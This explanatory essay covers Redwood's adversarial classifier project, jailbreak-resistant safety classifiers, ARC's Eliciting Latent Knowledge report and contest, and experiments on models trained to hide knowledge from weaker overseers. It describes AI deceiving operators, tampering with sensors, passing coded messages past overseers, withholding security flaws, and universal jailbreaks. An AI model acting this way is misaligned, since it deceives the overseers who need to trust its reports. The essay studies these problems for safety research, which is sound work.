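Ziegler's most important criticism was of the task itself. The classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence, but the catastrophes that worried Redwood, such as an AI hacking its own data centre and feeding its operators false information, would require great skill. Researchers might reduce mistakes about injuries by using a larger model without learning much about how to prevent deliberate harm.

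Redwood had known about this difference from the start. In September 2021, Shlegeris was not counting a case as a failure if the generator also seemed not to understand that someone had been hurt, but he was unsure whether that was the right rule. Christiano argued for the project in a post that MIRI linked in January 2022. He accepted that the classifier's failures were mistakes rather than part of a strategy to do harm when an opportunity arose, but thought this made the work perhaps half as useful, not a hundredth.

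A commenter on Ziegler's post offered some evidence that understanding was the obstacle. GPT-3 missed the injury in Thomas's passage when asked directly, but found it when prompted to work through the text step by step. Thomas replied that the passage had been built to fool a different model, so the relevant test was how easily someone could find a new failure by attacking GPT-3 itself.

Ziegler did not regard the project as evidence that adversarial training can't work, because Redwood's own mistakes could explain the result. That is reasonable, but it also means the experiment is little evidence of whether a better version would succeed. It does show that a capable team could follow a sensible plan for months and still not make a small classifier reliable at a task most people find easy. Yudkowsky was too optimistic in expecting success on the basic problem.

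In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, in January 2026, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed how the presentation had gone wrong. Shlegeris said the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly". Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff at the time, and he had felt pressure to make Redwood look strong and competent. He said the most helpful criticism came from Karnofsky, a member of Redwood's board. He wished the team had assumed its first paper would be poor and started with a one-month project. Redwood later moved into interpretability and then AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their operators.

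### Safety classifiers on deployed models

Classifiers have since become a practical defence for chatbots. They are meant to block things like help with biological or chemical weapons. The attackers are users looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which works for many different harmful requests.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but the prototype used a lot of computing power and refused too many harmless requests. In the accompanying 2025 paper of the same name, a sample of the attackers' prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone. Adding a classifier that checked users' inputs cut the rate to 2%, and also checking the model's outputs cut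 it to 0.5%.

An updated version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. When Anthropic offered rewards to anyone who could break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) then attacked Anthropic's earlier classifiers, found two broad types of weakness and designed a replacement. It refused 0.05% of real traffic and, according to Anthropic, needed only about 1% more computing power. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. Attacks could still have partly succeeded, so this is not the perfect record Redwood had wanted.

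At the end of 2025, the answer to Yudkowsky's question about fooling a retrained classifier was still yes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though for some models and types of request, finding them took more expert time than before. UKTN (2025) reported that the time had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase.

These figures can't be compared directly with Redwood's doubling. Redwood's contractors could watch the classifier's score change as they edited, an advantage that companies don't normally give attackers. On the other hand, Redwood could reject a quarter of harmless text without causing problems for users, while a chatbot that did the same would be nearly useless. The systems also address different threats. The newer ones protect against people who misuse a model, whereas Redwood was ultimately concerned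 with a model that might itself choose to cause harm. Success against jailbreaks doesn't show that a classifier would catch such a model.

Redwood's cycle of attacking and retraining resembles Anthropic's later work on constitutional classifiers, but Shlegeris said Ethan Perez of Anthropic had told him that the 2022 paper did not have much influence on that work. According to Shlegeris, the main differences were that Redwood had used an artificial definition of failure and had not yet thought of language models as systems that answer people's questions. Ryan Greenblatt, who joined Redwood in late 2021, thought the organisation should perhaps have built something like the constitutional classifiers itself in 2022 or 2023.

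## ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge

ARC applied Christiano's counterexample method most fully in its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021). It addresses how to train a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. ARC called this problem, ELK for short, "central to alignment" in the post announcing the report, *ARC's first technical report*.

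MIRI did not name the report in the text of its newsletter that winter. In December, MIRI gave most of the issue to transcripts of Yudkowsky, Christiano, Cotra and others arguing about AI risk, and listed only two outside items. In January, its only news of ARC's own work was that ARC was hiring researchers and research interns. The outside items in February were DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund and a new company called Aligned AI. Job seekers probably came across the report anyway, because ARC recommended it in *ARC is hiring* as probably the best way to understand its work. The report's absence from the newsletter is only weak evidence of what MIRI thought of it.

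### The diamond in the vault

The report's main example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with cameras and many mechanical devices. People can't operate the devices well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI does it for them. The AI uses a predictor, a model that takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the cameras will show afterwards. As in the human-feedback proposal from Christiano's earlier essay, the AI searches for actions whose forecast video people would rate highly.

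The AI might fail in the same way by swapping the diamond for a fake or feeding the camera a false picture, since the video would look just as good as one of the real diamond. Extra cameras would make this harder, but ARC didn't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the AI could find ways around them.

The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to forecast correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft. This information, which people lack, is the latent knowledge of the title. The proposed remedy is a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

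The difficulty is that two different reporters could do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator checks those points for the diamond and reports where it is. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

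Suppose people correctly label 10,000 cases. In 6,000 the diamond stays where it is, and in 4,000 the camera shows a thief taking it. The table adds one case that people can't judge.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | What people would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 quiet nights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4,000 visible thefts | No | No | No | No |
| One theft behind a perfect false picture | No | Yes | No | Yes |

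Both reporters get all 10,000 training cases right and would also get another 90,000 cases of the same kind right. They differ only on the hidden theft, which people can't label correctly because they don't know it happened. Labelling mistakes could make training favour the wrong reporter. If ten hidden thefts slipped into the original 10,000 cases and people labelled them safe, the human simulator would still match every label, while the direct translator would match only 9,990.

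### The builder and the breaker

The report presents Christiano's method as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a world in which that training could produce a human simulator instead of a direct translator. If the builder can't answer the objection, they have to propose something new.

The failure has to be unambiguous, meaning that the reporter gets a plain factual question wrong even though the model understands the question and has the right answer. For most of the report, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. It can be used to calculate probabilities for some variables from the values of others.

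One of the builder's ideas is to help people label harder cases by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool colleagues and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 gets it right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

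The builder then gives people AI assistants that run experiments and explain the results. The breaker's counterexample is that gradient descent, which trains the predictor by repeatedly adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its errors, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with less computation than any science people can follow. A future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. ARC wanted a method that added only a little to the computation needed for training. Within that limit, even people with assistants might not learn everything the predictor knows, and a reporter could simulate those better-informed people.

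People might instead adopt whatever Bayes net predicts best, without first working it out through science. That net might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond or a thief. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI and the people use different basic concepts. Much of ARC's research at the time was about how to translate between them.

The report considers penalising complex reporters. This might favour a direct translator, which needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people think. The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. The size of the human simulator depends only on people, whereas the translator may grow with the predictor. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a human simulator takes 1 billion parameters and a direct translator takes 1% as many as the predictor. With a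 predictor of 10 billion parameters, the translator needs only 100 million, so the penalty favours it. With a predictor of 1 trillion, the translator needs 10 billion, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

ARC also considered penalising slow reporters. A human simulator has to reconstruct what a person would believe to answer even one question, while a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, so a limit on computing time might favour the translator. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables, the translator may have to consult a great many of them to look up an answer. The human simulator also doesn't have to solve every hard problem, only match the translator on the training questions. An encrypted message, for example, might defeat both. ARC thought this approach was more promising than the earlier ones, because someone might still devise training questions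 that a direct translator could answer much faster than a human simulator.

One refinement was to reward reporters for answering from an early stage of the predictor's calculations, before it has computed the final video. The breaker then imagined a thief who rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. At that early stage, the predictor has already computed that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be stolen, so the reporter can answer soonest by reporting what people will believe.

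None of the report's strategies worked in every case ARC could imagine. Christiano still thought there was about a 50% chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### The prize contest

In early 2022 ARC invited other people to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle every counterexample on ARC's list. A strategy could win without solving ELK, as long as the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it.

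In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Sam Marks won the largest award, $20,000. Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, won $10,000 and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but as a member of ARC's board he couldn't accept a prize.

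The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in the contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. That was slightly more than Open Philanthropy had given ARC by July 2022. Nobody won $50,000, and most entrants explored approaches that ARC had also considered. The table shows some of the main ideas.

| Proposal | Why it might favour a direct translator | ARC's counterexample |
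|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI do a task | True answers carry useful information about the world | The reporter passes coded messages in answers that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon |
| Penalise abrupt changes of answer | If a thief covers the camera a little faster each time, a person's belief flips once the cover-up becomes too quick to see, though the truth hasn't changed | The predictor's internal state may also change abruptly, as a sentence does when someone inserts "not" |
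| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Compression could remove the details needed to imitate people | The most efficient compression may keep only what people would believe |
| Alter the predictor's state to change one answer, then check the others | A direct translator's other answers should change in sensible ways | The reporter treats the alteration as a signal and simulates what a person would say in the new situation |
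| Train reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A reporter that starts out honest may need only small updates | The predictor may develop a completely new way of modelling the world, which a human simulator can cover more simply |

ARC gave prizes to proposals that forced the breaker to make an additional pessimistic assumption. For instance, a reporter could pass information to another AI by varying its wording, so proposals that allowed this earned at most an honourable mention. Proposals that blocked such easy channels could win a prize, because the breaker then had to assume that subtler codes were also easy to use.

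ARC was less sure of some counterexamples than others. It didn't know whether a computer could feasibly compress the predictor's state by simulating people, and it expected that the best compressor in practice would use something like direct translation in some places.

### Whether the worst case matters

When ARC announced the prizes, it acknowledged that the situations in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". A commenter on the contest results thought that insisting on the worst case was a mistake "that locks out the most promising directions". Many reporters fit the same training data, so choosing the right one requires an assumption about how the predictor is built, and no useful assumption will hold for every imaginable predictor.

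Xu had already explained in the same discussion that ARC would keep trying to solve the whole problem until it found a fundamental reason why this was impossible. He put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. The report gives two main reasons for this ambition. The first is that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. The second is that researchers can reject many ideas on paper in the time it takes to test one on a real model. The report also argues that a failed search would be useful, because it would show developers what to measure and which methods to have ready.

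These are good reasons to look for a guarantee, but not evidence that one exists. The counterexamples show that a training method could produce a human simulator. ARC's argument can't establish how often that would happen, which is partly a question for experiments.

### Experiments on real models

Burns and colleagues made an early attempt in 2022. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reports that they found patterns in language models' internal activity that tracked whether statements were true, without using true-or-false labels. But on questions people can answer, the truth usually matches what people believe, so a pattern that seems to track truth may instead track human belief. The same problem arises with the two reporters, whose answers match on the 10,000 labelled cases.

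The research group EleutherAI followed with *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which used models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Later researchers have also made models that hide information the researchers already know, to check whether a method recovers it.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it:

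- One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. Its main training set was 300 conversations.
- One obeyed coded instructions without revealing what they meant. It learned from 43,000 examples.
- One gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender. It learned from 500 examples.

The researchers then tested whether different techniques helped another language model guess the secret. The most effective was to write the start of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. Methods that examined the model's internal activity also helped consistently, but less. This is encouraging for simple methods, but all the secrets were ordinary human concepts that the models could easily put into words, whereas ARC was worried about knowledge that might not translate easily.

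Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, came closer to ARC's vault example by giving the model an overseer that knew less than it did. They collected 500 pieces of code with security flaws, half easy to find and half hard. A small language model served as the overseer. On the test examples, it found about 91% of the easy flaws but only 8% of the hard ones, while a larger model found about 98% and 71%. They then trained the larger model to report the easy flaws and withhold the hard ones. Like a human simulator, it became reliable only where the overseer could check its answers.

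Early versions were poor tests because they revealed the hidden flaws too easily, either under repeated questioning or after a little further training on unrelated material. Finke and colleagues therefore trained the model to resist both. The final version withstood questioning much better than earlier models of this kind, but further training could still partly overcome its resistance.

This model already had the withheld flaws in human language, because it wrote them in private reasoning that the overseer couldn't see. The researchers had also trained it to withhold them, so the experiment helps compare methods for recovering hidden knowledge but can't show how often ordinary training would produce a model that hides things.

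*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a way to get better answers without first making a model hide anything. During training, the model learns from evaluators of varying quality and is told how good each one is. In use, it is asked to answer for an ideal evaluator. ARC had discussed a similar idea during the contest and worried that the model might learn to imitate each level of evaluator it had seen, then behave badly when asked about a level absent from training.

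### ARC's later approach

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* later described most of the report's strategies as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". ARC still wanted to solve ELK, but by finding explanations for what a model does.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returned to the diamond example. Normally the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond will be there. If someone has rigged the camera, the forecast is the same but has a different cause. ARC hoped to detect this difference in cause even if nobody could translate the predictor's concepts.

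*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* broke the plan into three steps: define mathematically what counts as an explanation, find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether a given output happened for the usual reason. ARC thought the second step was the riskiest. ARC's paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* is about the first step, which ARC described as central to its approach to ELK.

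The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made little progress on the check for unusual causes. In the more recent *Mike's-Eye View* post, an ARC researcher listed the check as optional and "mostly on the back burner", and could not say how it would work. ARC is concentrating on why models perform well in training.

Christiano described ARC's current approach in *Returning to ARC* in 2026. He hopes that explaining why a model performs well in training will let researchers predict when it will stop performing well, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
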